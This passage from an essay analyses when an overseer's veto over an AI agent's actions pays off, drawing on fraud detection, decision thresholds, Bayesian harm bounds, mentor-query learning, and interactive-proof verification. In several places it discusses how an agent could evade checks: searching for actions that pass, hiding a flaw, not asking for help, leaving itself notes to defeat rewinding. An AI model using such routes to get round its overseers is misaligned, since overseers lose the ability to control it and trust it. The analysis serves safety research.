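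Dyck and colleagues explain this partly by access. An employee may come across a fraud at work, but an outside investigator has to search for it among thousands of honest companies. Incentives also matter. American law gives people who report fraud against the government a share of the money recovered. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Without a reward, employees often have more to lose than to gain by speaking up. Of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly as a result.

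All of these frauds were caught. To estimate how many go undetected, the same three economists used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large American public companies. After Enron's fraud emerged in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and short sellers all had reason to examine those companies closely.

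Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared these clients with other companies, counting only frauds that had begun before the extra scrutiny. If both groups had committed fraud equally often, and the scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's clients, then

share of frauds normally caught = exposure rate at other companies / exposure rate at Andersen's clients.

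For example, if 2% of other companies and 6% of Andersen's clients were found to have committed fraud, the normal detection rate would be one in three. From the real data, the economists also estimated a rate of about one in three, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. The scrutiny probably missed some frauds, in which case the true detection rate is lower. They estimate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

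The estimate would be wrong if Andersen's clients had already been more dishonest than other audit firms' clients, but Dyck and colleagues cite earlier studies that found no such difference. The estimate also relies on alleged fraud, since companies almost always settle these cases without admitting wrongdoing. If suspicion of Andersen led people to treat honest mistakes as fraud, the true detection rate could be higher than one in three.

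The result is only partly encouraging for oversight. People found evidence of many undetected frauds once they had a reason to look. But in normal times, concealment defeated most of the checks, even though the people hiding the frauds were not much smarter than the people looking for them.

### The warnings about Madoff

Even a person who sees through a fraud may be unable to stop it. Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, ran a huge fraud in which he paid investors' withdrawals with other investors' money. He claimed to hold shares in large companies and to use options to limit losses. Harry Markopolos, a derivatives specialist in Boston, tried to work out how this strategy could produce the steady gains Madoff reported and concluded that it could not. Among other problems, Madoff would have needed more options than existed on the exchange. Markopolos could see this by checking whether Madoff's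 account of his own trading was possible, without having to forecast share prices better than anyone else.

Markopolos first took his suspicions about Madoff to the SEC in 2000. He tried again several times, and in 2005 sent a long memo titled *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*. He could not bet against Madoff's business because it had no publicly traded shares to sell short. The fraud continued until December 2008, when the financial crisis led investors to ask for more money than Madoff had, and he confessed.

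The SEC had the power to stop Madoff all along. Its inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantial complaints about him since 1992, some of them from Markopolos, and had examined or investigated him several times. But its staff never confirmed with an independent party that his trades had taken place.

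## How accurate must a veto be to be worth having?

The SEC's failure to stop Madoff was a miss: an overseer let a harmful action through. Shutting down an honest fund manager would have been a false alarm. An overseer that judges uncertain cases will make both mistakes, and how many of each it can tolerate depends on how much harm each does.

### When stopping an action pays

Suppose an action has probability p of being harmful. Let B be the benefit lost by stopping a harmless action, and L the net loss from allowing a harmful action instead of stopping it. Stopping the action has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, because the action may have been harmless. Allowing it has an expected cost of pL. Stopping is therefore better when pL > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to

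p > B / (B + L).

If allowing a harmful action is as bad as stopping a harmless one, the overseer should stop actions that are more likely than not to be harmful. If it is 99 times as bad, the overseer should stop any action with more than a 1% chance of being harmful.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve card payments. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. For a $1,000 payment, B is $40 and L is $1,020, so the bank should refuse if the chance of fraud is above 3.8%, which means refusing even a payment that is 95% likely to be legitimate. For a $50 payment, the threshold is 23%.

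### A veto that is usually wrong

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent proposes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. The overseer catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 95 harmful actions and 9,999 harmless ones, so only 0.94% of the flagged actions are harmful.

Stopping all the flagged actions prevents losses of 95L but gives up benefits of 9,999B, so it is worthwhile only if L is more than about 105 times B. For example, if a harmless action saves an hour of work, a harmful one has to waste more than about 105 hours.

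An investor with this hit rate who made 10,094 even-money bets of $1 each would win 95, lose 9,999, and be down $9,904 overall. Even-money bets exaggerate the investor's disadvantage relative to an overseer, since investors can also buy bets that pay 105 times the stake or more. But competition among traders tends to remove the profit from such bets, as it does with shares. An overseer has no such competitors, so a correct veto is worth as much as the harm it prevents.

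A veto can still be the wrong policy if misses do too little or too much harm. The table gives the total expected loss from three policies, in multiples of B, assuming that doing nothing is harmless.

| Cost of a miss (L) | Allow everything | Stop flagged actions | Stop everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50B | 5,000 | 10,249 | 999,900 |
| 1,000B | 100,000 | 14,999 | 999,900 |
| 1,000,000B | 100,000,000 | 5,009,999 | 999,900 |

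With these error rates, stopping only flagged actions is the best of the three policies when L is between about 105 and 198,000 times B. Above that range, even unflagged actions are too risky to allow.

Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to test a patient before treatment. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the lower threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one. A test is worth doing only between the thresholds, where its result can change the decision. The same reasoning gives a range of base rates for which an overseer's check is useful. If L is 1,000B and the check uses no resources, the overseer in the example is useful when between about 1 in 95,000 and 1 in 52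 of the agent's actions are harmful.

### Where accuracy matters

When harmful actions are rare, reducing false alarms does more to make a veto worth having than catching more harm. If the overseer caught 99% of harmful actions instead of 95%, the share of flagged actions that were harmful would rise only from 0.94% to 0.98%. If it still caught 95% but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless actions, the share would rise to 8.7%, and stopping flagged actions would be worthwhile once L exceeded about 10.5B. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate also limits software that looks for break-ins to computer systems, because break-ins are rare.

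The overseer does not need accurate probabilities for every action. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) examines language models that predict whether an action will be hazardous and then allow or reject it. A prediction error changes the decision only if it moves the estimate across the threshold, so a model's average error does not determine how good its decisions are. Suppose L is 1,000B, which puts the threshold at about 0.1%. An overseer who estimates a 60% risk at 5% is off by 55 percentage points but still stops the action. If the overseer instead estimates a 0.5% risk at 0.02%, the error is less than half a percentage point, but it lets the action through.

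This makes a veto easier than forecasting in one respect, but it also requires the overseer to tell very small risks apart. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that a cost-based threshold needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. Ranking actions correctly from safest to most dangerous isn't enough. If the ranking is right but the probabilities are wrong, the overseer can adjust the threshold using cases whose outcomes are known. With a threshold of 0.1%, though, it would need about 10,000 borderline cases to see ten harmful ones, and it cannot safely collect them if the harm is irreversible.

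### Misses add up

The overseer in the example misses five of the 100 harmful actions on average. If it has an independent 95% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. To bring this below 1%, the overseer would have to catch about 99.99% of harmful actions.

The misses may not be independent. Suppose the overseer has a 5% chance of being unable to detect this type of harm at all, and otherwise catches every case. It still misses five of the 100 harmful actions on average. The chance that any get through is only 5%, but if one does, all 100 do. Both the average number of misses and the chance that any get through could be higher if the agent searches for actions that will pass the check.

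How much this matters depends on whether people can undo the damage. An investor who loses money on five shares can make it back on others, and can avoid ruin by keeping each holding small and not borrowing or selling short. An overseer may have no way to limit the damage from a single action, and later good decisions may not repair it. If one of the 100 harmful actions is irreversible, the overseer has a 5% chance of letting it through. If the agent proposes another million actions every month, again including one that is irreversible, the chance of letting at least one irreversible action through reaches 64% after 20 months.

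The threshold rule accounts for irreversible harm only through the size of L, which people may struggle to estimate. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which proposes a check for AI agents that act on stored information, adds a separate limit on the probability of serious harm. An action goes ahead only if its expected loss is low enough, its chance of a large loss is below the limit, and acting is no worse than abstaining. But a limit on each action limits the total risk only if it accounts for the number of actions. To keep the chance of catastrophe below 1% over a million actions, the average risk per action has to be below about 1 in 100 million.

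### What happens after a veto

A veto can avoid misses by stopping everything. In the example, this would prevent all 100 harmful actions and give up the benefit of the other 999,900. Stopping everything is perfectly safe only if doing nothing is harmless. A system that drafts emails can safely stop at any time, but one that controls a ventilator can't.

The threshold formula can include the harm done by the default action. Suppose a veto always causes some harm D. Stopping a harmless action then costs B + D, and stopping a harmful one saves only L − D. The threshold becomes

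p > (B + D) / (B + L).

Each flagged action has a 0.94% chance of being harmful. If L is 1,000B and the default is harmless, the threshold is about 0.1%, so the overseer should stop the flagged actions. If D is 10B, the threshold rises to 1.1%, so the overseer should let them through. A miss would still do 100 times as much harm as the default, but the overseer would impose the default more than 100 times for each harmful action it stopped. If D is as large as L, a veto never helps.

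*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes an overseer that only makes predictions and rejects another AI system's action when the probability of harm is too high. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues develop this idea in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). Their system withholds an answer if it predicts that releasing it would increase the probability of harm by too much compared with saying nothing. They note that this assumes withholding is the conservative option. If abstaining is also risky, the threshold needs a separate analysis, and a system that takes actions needs a conservative default.

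A default of delaying flagged actions for review, instead of cancelling them, can also reduce the cost of false alarms. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses a standard model in which a review costs C and prevents a loss of L if the answer under review is faulty. The review is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above C/L. If a review costs a tenth of B, reviewing all 10,094 flagged actions costs about 1,009B, which is worthwhile when L is above roughly 10.6B. This assumes that reviewers always reach the right answer, which is doubtful if the agent understands the action better than they do.

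The overseer must also let enough useful work through. Even a low false alarm rate can interrupt most jobs that take many actions. If a harmless job takes 100 actions and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, only about 37% of such jobs will finish without an interruption. The University of Texas's *Intrusion Detection* lecture notes warn that frequent false alarms may also lead people to disable or ignore a detector.

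### Bounding the probability of harm

The threshold rule assumes that the overseer knows p. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) examine what an overseer can do when it is unsure how the world works. The overseer starts with a list of theories, each weighted by a prior probability. As data come in, theories that predicted the data well gain weight and the others lose it. Each theory also gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm.

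Suppose theory X has 90% of the weight, theory Y has 9% and theory Z has 1%. The chance of harm is 0.01% under X, 0.05% under Y and 5% under Z, so the weighted average is about 0.06%. With L at 1,000B, this is below the threshold of about 0.1%, and an overseer that used the average would allow the action. But if theory Z is true, the risk is about 50 times the threshold. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a theory that is cautious but still plausible, so that its estimate is unlikely to be lower than the true probability.

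Their first theorem picks the theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability, which here is Z. It proves that, after enough data, the harm probability under the chosen theory will be at least as high as the true one. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The true theory is on the list and starts with a weight above zero. If it is missing, the weight may settle on the closest available theories, which could rate a deadly action as harmless.
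- The observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Without this, the weight on the true theory may never approach 100%. An agent whose actions change what it sees next will usually break this assumption.
- The theories are all different, and there are no more of them than could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The data could never separate two identical theories, and the proof does not work for larger collections.

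The theorem also doesn't say how much data is enough, so an overseer could not tell when the guarantee had begun to apply.

A second theorem does not require independent data. The overseer ranks the theories by weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm probability among the kept theories. With α at 0.5%, it would keep Z and stop the action, but with α at 5%, it would drop Z and allow it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the overseer never underestimates an action's probability of harm.

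The guarantee holds only if the true theory stays on the list, and nobody knows that theory's starting weight. If α is too large, the overseer may discard the true theory and lose the guarantee. If α is very small, the overseer has to take far-fetched theories seriously. With 1,024 theories that start with equal weight, 95% confidence requires α to be below about 1 in 20,000.

Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simulated game with that many theories. On each of up to 25 turns, an agent chose among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and a reward above a set limit caused an explosion that ended the game. With a very small α, the overseer rejected almost everything, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With a large α, the overseer rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. With an α in between, it did about as well as an overseer that used the weighted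 average.

Another experiment used an overseer that knew the true probability of an explosion. When it allowed any action with a risk of up to 10%, explosions were still common. If every action carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns would be 93%. Even an overseer that knows the exact risk of each action does not prevent a catastrophe if its threshold is too high for the number of actions.

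Both theorems assume that the overseer can calculate the weights exactly, which is infeasible for a realistic set of theories. A trained neural network could estimate them, but its errors might be dangerous, and the agent might learn to exploit them. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues addresses part of this problem by bounding the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound multiplies two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among predictors with similar scores on the training objective. The other is the most that training could multiply that share. The researchers argue that both numbers should be small, but they have not measured them for a real system. The bound also excludes harm from errors caused by too little data.

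### Asking for help

An overseer may not need to check every action if the agent can recognise when it needs help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can act alone or ask a mentor to show it what to do. They calculate the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe by multiplying its chances at each step. They want this overall chance to approach the mentor's as the number of steps grows, while the agent asks for help less and less often.

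They first prove that this is impossible in general. In their worst case, the possible situations fall into many groups, and learning the safe action in one group reveals nothing about the others. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most groups. Each wrong guess may carry only a small risk, but the risks accumulate. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of surviving 100,000 wrong guesses is about 0.005%, whereas the mentor could have avoided catastrophe with certainty.

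The goal becomes achievable if the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues' agent learns the rule from the mentor's answers. Before taking an action, it compares the situation with earlier ones in which the mentor chose that action, and it asks for help if the difference is too large. Learning the rule keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking for help in unfamiliar situations keeps the risk from each mistake small. The table lists the main assumptions behind this result.

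| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The mentor's rule comes from a known, learnable class | In the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe |
| No opponent can choose the exact situations the agent meets, or the class meets a stricter standard of learnability | It is not known whether a guarantee is possible in general |
| The mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in similar situations | A single mistake may be fatal, and no agent can avoid all mistakes |
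| The agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are | It may not ask when it needs to |
| The mentor is almost always safe | The agent may do nearly as well as the mentor and still cause a catastrophe |

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where some mistakes are permanent. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its requests for help become rarer, though possibly very slowly. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the upper bound on total requests over T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With n = 10, the agent would need about 10^22 times as many steps before the bound on its rate of requests fell to a tenth of its earlier value. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for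 practical use, partly because recognising unfamiliar situations reliably is still an open problem.

The mentor can be less capable than the agent, which is encouraging for people overseeing a stronger system. But the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor, so the overseers may not benefit from its greater skill. The guarantee also depends on the agent asking for help when the algorithm requires it. An agent with other aims could fail to ask, and the overseer would then have to notice unfamiliar situations without being alerted.

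## Is a veto a case of checking being easier than producing?

An overseer that cannot count on the agent to ask for help has to check the agent's proposals itself. Barnett argued for such checking because evaluating is usually easier than generating. Computer science supports that claim for problems whose answers come with evidence that is quick to check. Judging whether an action is safe is often a harder kind of problem, but an overseer with a veto can also refuse any action it cannot judge.

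### Answers that are quick to check

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but confirming that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication. The pair is a witness, or evidence that lets a checker confirm a claim quickly. A completed Sudoku is also a witness. The solver may run into many dead ends, but the checker only has to look for repeated digits in the rows, columns and boxes.

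Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the usual definitions of P and NP. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than n^k, where n is the size of the problem and k is a constant. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Factoring is in NP, and online encryption depends on how hard it is to find the prime factors of very large numbers. Everything in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the proposed solution and solve the problem itself, but an overseer that cannot solve the problem cannot check it this way.

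Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives a larger example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Suppose an employee of Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. There are far too many groups of 300 to try, and nobody knows a significantly faster method than trying them all. But to check a given list of 300 names, a computer only needs to look up 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs.

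Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that finding a solution can be fundamentally harder than checking one. Nobody has proved this, although AI systems have recently proved several related results. In October 2026, OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, under which every method of solving 3-SAT, a standard NP problem, would need at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where c is some constant above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm needs about 2^(n log log n / √(log n)) steps, and this exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Finding solutions is therefore easier than many researchers had assumed, but only for problems too large to fit in any computer's memory. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm still tries every possibility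 on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Fortnow cautions in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that whether P ≠ NP remains open, because calculations using only addition and multiplication may be much weaker than ordinary computer programs. He believes P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Scott Aaronson wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the October result lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and the November one raised it to 96%.

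Settling whether P equals NP would tell an overseer little. Fortnow points out that P might equal NP only through an algorithm too slow to use, or the two might differ while existing software solves the cases people care about well enough. NP also contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check. A proof that P ≠ NP would show that some of these solutions are harder to find than to check, but it would not show that an agent's plans are quick to check.

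### A hard search with an easy check

A mathematical discovery from July 2026 is close to the best case for a weaker checker. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first.

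On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it the same day with the proof-checking software Isabelle. They report that Akhil Mathew prompted the question and that the AI system Claude Fable did work leading to the counterexample.

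The mathematician Terence Tao sets out the check in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, so the conjecture applies to it. But the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). It therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point to three places. A reader can check this by hand. For example, the map's third coordinate is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which at the second point gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The other coordinates take slightly longer, and the determinant needs only routine algebra.

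Finding the map was much harder. Its determinant could have had 1,299 non-constant terms, and all of them had to cancel. The map consists of three polynomials, each with at most 120 coefficients, so there were far more conditions to satisfy than numbers to adjust. Tao thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

People could check this result easily because one counterexample is enough to show that the conjecture is false. If the AI system had concluded that the conjecture was true, the checkers would have needed a proof that covered every polynomial map. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions, where the lack of a known counterexample does not prove that none exists.

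### Things that are easy to make and hard to check

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that checking is easier than producing only among problems that are easy to check in the first place. He gives the example of programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints a word and stops will do, but no method can correctly decide for every program whether it halts. A program might, for instance, search for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stop only if it found one. To know whether that program halts, the checker would have to know whether the axioms are consistent.

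Factoring is a milder example. Anyone can make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes. If the primes are large, someone who sees only the product has no known quick way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. The person who made the number could let them confirm it easily by revealing the primes. How easy an answer is to check can therefore depend on what its producer supplies with it.

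Some of Wentworth's critics consider the halting example unfair because the producer can choose any program, while the checker must handle every program. They argue that an equal task for the producer would be to list all programs that halt, which is also impossible. That is a reasonable complaint about the slogan, but an overseer does face the unequal version, because the agent chooses which plan to propose and the overseer has to deal with whatever it proposes. A commenter on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) makes the same point about software. People who write their own code can stay within what they understand, but a reviewer may face methods they have never seen, so writing code is often easier than validating someone else's.

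### Asking the agent to try again

The critics' better reply is that a checker does not have to judge every program. It can accept the programs it understands and ask the producer to try again on the rest. A checker that accepted only programs without loops or recursion, for example, would never approve one that ran forever. An honest producer could easily satisfy this rule, because plenty of simple programs halt.

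But sending a program back is itself a veto, with another attempt as the default action. The checker's job is easy only because it may send back programs that are hard to check. The argument that a veto will work because checking is easy is therefore partly circular.

Refusing the hard cases also loses value. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 harmless actions worth one unit each, and the overseer can confirm that 600 of them are safe. The agent reworks another 300 into simpler versions that the overseer can confirm, but these are worth only 0.7 units each. It finds no checkable version of the last 100. The total value is 600 + 210 = 810 units, so the overseer has given up 19% of the possible value without preventing any harm.

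This loss will probably grow as the agent gets stronger relative to the overseer, because the overseer will understand fewer of its best proposals. A human reviewer who allowed only moves they could justify might well have stopped the queen sacrifice that saved Leela's game against Stockfish. Asking for simpler plans can leave the agent doing little more than the overseer could have done alone.

Trying again also helps only when the overseer realises that it is unsure. Another commenter on Wentworth's essay distinguishes work that leaves a reviewer uncertain from work that the reviewer wrongly approves. Uncertain cases mostly take more time, but a wrong approval means the reviewer has missed a flaw. The commenter expects good reviewers to make this mistake rarely, though code review still misses some bugs. Even a low rate of wrong approvals may be too high for an agent that takes a million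 actions, and an agent that wanted to hide a flaw could raise that rate.

### The refrigerator dispute

Wentworth thinks that much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano about AI comes down to how easy checking is. In his account, Christiano believes that people can generally verify solutions easily, and so expects that they can delegate much of AI safety work to AI systems. Wentworth doubts this because of the products in his own house. He expects that close research into his keyboard, monitor, desk, refrigerator or any other possession would usually uncover flaws that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. Since buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

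This is an impression, and testing it would take detailed research into many products. One commenter has had the opposite experience, mostly discovering clever features when learning more about popular products. The commenter also argues that a buyer has much less time than a full investigation would take, and only needs the purchase to improve their life. Delegating a job is worthwhile if checking the result to an acceptable standard takes less work than doing the job.

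Wentworth also makes a more theoretical argument that choosing the refrigerator that best serves his long-term values is not a problem in NP, because he could not write down a test that only the right refrigerator would pass. If an AI system gave him a mathematical proof that one model was best, he could not tell whether the proof made correct assumptions about his values. Another commenter replies that this choice is not a problem in the complexity theorist's sense, because nobody can describe a method that would solve it given enough computing time. By contrast, one can describe such a method for counting every solution of a logical formula. If the commenter is right, complexity theory provides no evidence about whether people choose refrigerators well or badly.

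The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Suppose a new refrigerator takes 100,000 hours to design and build and 100 hours to investigate thoroughly, and a buyer spends one hour in the shop. Checking is then 1,000 times easier than producing, as the slogan says, but it still takes 100 times longer than the buyer will spend, so Wentworth is also right that the buyer will miss things.

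For an overseer, the useful comparison is between the work a check requires and the work the overseer can do. The time the overseer would have needed to produce the plan doesn't matter, because the agent produces the plans. If the agent writes a plan every minute and each takes a person 100 hours to check, people will fall behind even if they would have needed years to write one themselves.

Wentworth's standard is also higher than a veto requires. A refrigerator that wastes electricity is a poor choice, but most households are better off with it than with no refrigerator, so an overseer who compared it only with that default would be right to allow the purchase. The example is more worrying if the hidden flaw is a fire hazard, because a shopper is no more likely to notice faulty wiring than poor efficiency.

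### Showing harm and showing safety

An action is harmful if it can lead to serious harm by at least one route. Finding one such route is therefore enough to show that an action is harmful, but showing that it is safe requires ruling out every route. In Tong's warehouse, a sensor reading that showed a failing bracket would have justified stopping the robot's grab. A reading that showed a sound bracket would not have shown that the grab was safe, because the load might still have been too heavy for the robot or somebody might have been standing in the aisle.

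*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser reviewing a conference schedule written by a language model. The model claims that the schedule has no conflicts, but it has put the same speaker in a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. The organiser can reject the schedule after comparing those two entries, without reading the rest or writing a better one. To accept it, the organiser needs evidence about every speaker and room.

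The Facebook problem has the same imbalance. A list of 300 mutual friends proves that such a group exists, but nobody knows of comparably short evidence that would always prove a network contains no such group. Research papers are similar, as Wentworth notes. A reader can look for invented data, or for signs that the researchers kept changing their analysis until they got the result they wanted, but a paper that shows neither may still be wrong.

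Flagging a harmful action can therefore be easy even when clearing a safe one is hard. But a short witness can take a long time to find. A programmer can usually confirm a security hole quickly once someone points it out, even if it went unnoticed for years. An overseer could use this by having other AI systems look for flaws and checking only what they report. When the reports stop, though, the overseer can't conclude that no flaws remain.

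How reassuring that is depends on how good the search was. Suppose 1% of an agent's plans are harmful, and a search finds the flaw in 80% of harmful plans and never raises a false alarm. A plan that survives the search still has about a 0.2% chance of being harmful. With L at 1,000B, that is above the threshold of about 0.1%, so the overseer should stop the plan even though nobody has found a flaw in it. A second search of the same quality would lower the risk to about 0.04%, and the plan could go ahead, provided the second search would not miss the same flaws as the first.

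Some harmful actions may have no short witness, because the harm depends on what the agent does next and how people respond. In chess, a single checkmating reply can prove that a move was a blunder. Proving that a quieter move loses may require finding an answer to every defence, then to every defence after that. An agent's early steps towards taking control of an organisation could resemble the quieter move, since each might look harmless and an overseer would have to examine many possible futures to see where they led.

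An overseer can decide who has to produce the evidence. If it allows every action that nobody has shown to be harmful, it needs only one witness to justify each veto, but it will miss any harm that nobody finds. If it instead stops every action that nobody has shown to be safe, it will miss less harm but veto many more safe actions. This second rule makes sense only if little is lost by taking the default action instead, or if the agent can provide good evidence of safety.

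### How an agent can supply the evidence

Computer scientists have long studied how a weak verifier can question a powerful prover that it does not trust. In an interactive proof, an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

Matrix multiplication, which Zhang and colleagues use as an example, shows how little computation a verifier may need. Suppose an agent multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and claims that the product is C. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way would take a billion multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about three million steps. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ with a probability of at least one half. An incorrect C has less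 than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 such tests.

The verifier can rule out every error in C without searching for particular ones, because any error, however small, shows up in at least half of the possible tests. An error in the conference schedule may show up in far fewer. If the schedule must meet 100 requirements and breaks one, a randomly chosen check has only a 1% chance of finding the problem. The organiser would need 299 random checks for a 95% chance of catching it, which is about three times the work of checking every requirement once. If a bad schedule always broke at least ten requirements, 29 random checks would be enough. Random checks therefore save work only when a false claim would fail many of the possible checks.

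Zhang and colleagues extend interactive proofs to human verifiers, who make mistakes. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

1 − c(1 − q).

The person starts with a score of 1 and divides it by this number after each passed check. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out. Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers to the person's questions.

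Careful rules also reject some true claims. The table assumes that a false claim would fail at least 10% of correctly performed checks, that δ is 5%, and that the model always gives adequate answers. The last column shows the theory's guaranteed minimum chance of accepting a true claim. The actual chance could be higher, because a badly performed check may still give the right result.

| Chance of performing each check correctly | Passed checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
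|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 29 | 97% |
| 99% | 29 | 75% |
| 90% | 32 | 3% |

Breaking a task into smaller checks makes each one easier to perform, but every extra check is another chance to reject a true claim. When a proposal requires many checks, a reviewer who makes a mistake on one in ten might veto nearly every sound proposal while following the rule faithfully. Zhang and colleagues did not test the method on people, and their simulations with language models in both roles gave mixed results.

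Other researchers have used the fact that an overseer may control the computer on which the agent runs. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) considers a long computation that draws on many separate judgements, such as an expert's opinions on hundreds of pages of company records. The paper requires the computation to be robust, meaning that changing a small fraction of the judgements would not change the final result.

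For example, suppose 1,000 judgements come out 700 to 300 in favour of a conclusion, and the agent claims that the majority was against it. To be consistent, the agent has to misreport at least 200 of the judgements. A verifier who looks up 14 of the 1,000 at random has about a 96% chance of finding a false one.

The agent might try to avoid this by changing its answers depending on which judgements the verifier asks about. Guan and colleagues' verifier therefore saves the agent's state just after the agent has settled on its answers, and restores that state after each question. The agent cannot remember the earlier questions, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit them. The method does not assume that any AI system is truthful, unlike debate, a related proposal in which two systems argue for opposite answers and one of them has to argue for the truth. But the guarantee fails if the agent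 can leave itself notes somewhere that the verifier does not restore.

Guan and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. A simple program judged an image from six of its pixels, and the computation took a majority vote over many such judgements. There were up to about 67 million judgements, but the verifier had to look up a median of only about 76 of them. For the largest computations, the verifier took roughly an eighth as long as running the computation directly, although the prover took about 60 times as long.

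Changing one judgement rarely alters a majority vote, but it can alter the answer to many questions that matter for a veto. If the question is whether any of a million proposed actions would be catastrophic, changing a single judgement from "no" to "yes" changes the answer. The agent would have to lie about only one action, and a random sample of 76 would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. The method saves the most work when the answer rests on broad agreement among many judgements, and the least when it depends on one rare case.

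These methods also require a precise claim. "This schedule has no conflicts" is precise because the organiser can list the requirements before questioning the model. Before a model could prove "This plan will not hurt anyone", somebody would have to decide what counts as hurting people and which routes to harm the proof has to cover. Wentworth describes the same difficulty with code from a contractor. Software can prove that a program meets a formal specification, but writing the specification may take as much work as writing the program, and a security expert would still distrust its assumptions. An agent can make a claim easy to check, but the overseer still has to choose the right claim to ask about.

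### Three different tasks

A veto resembles checking an answer only if the agent or someone else can supply a witness. Without one, the overseer must still choose between the action and the default.

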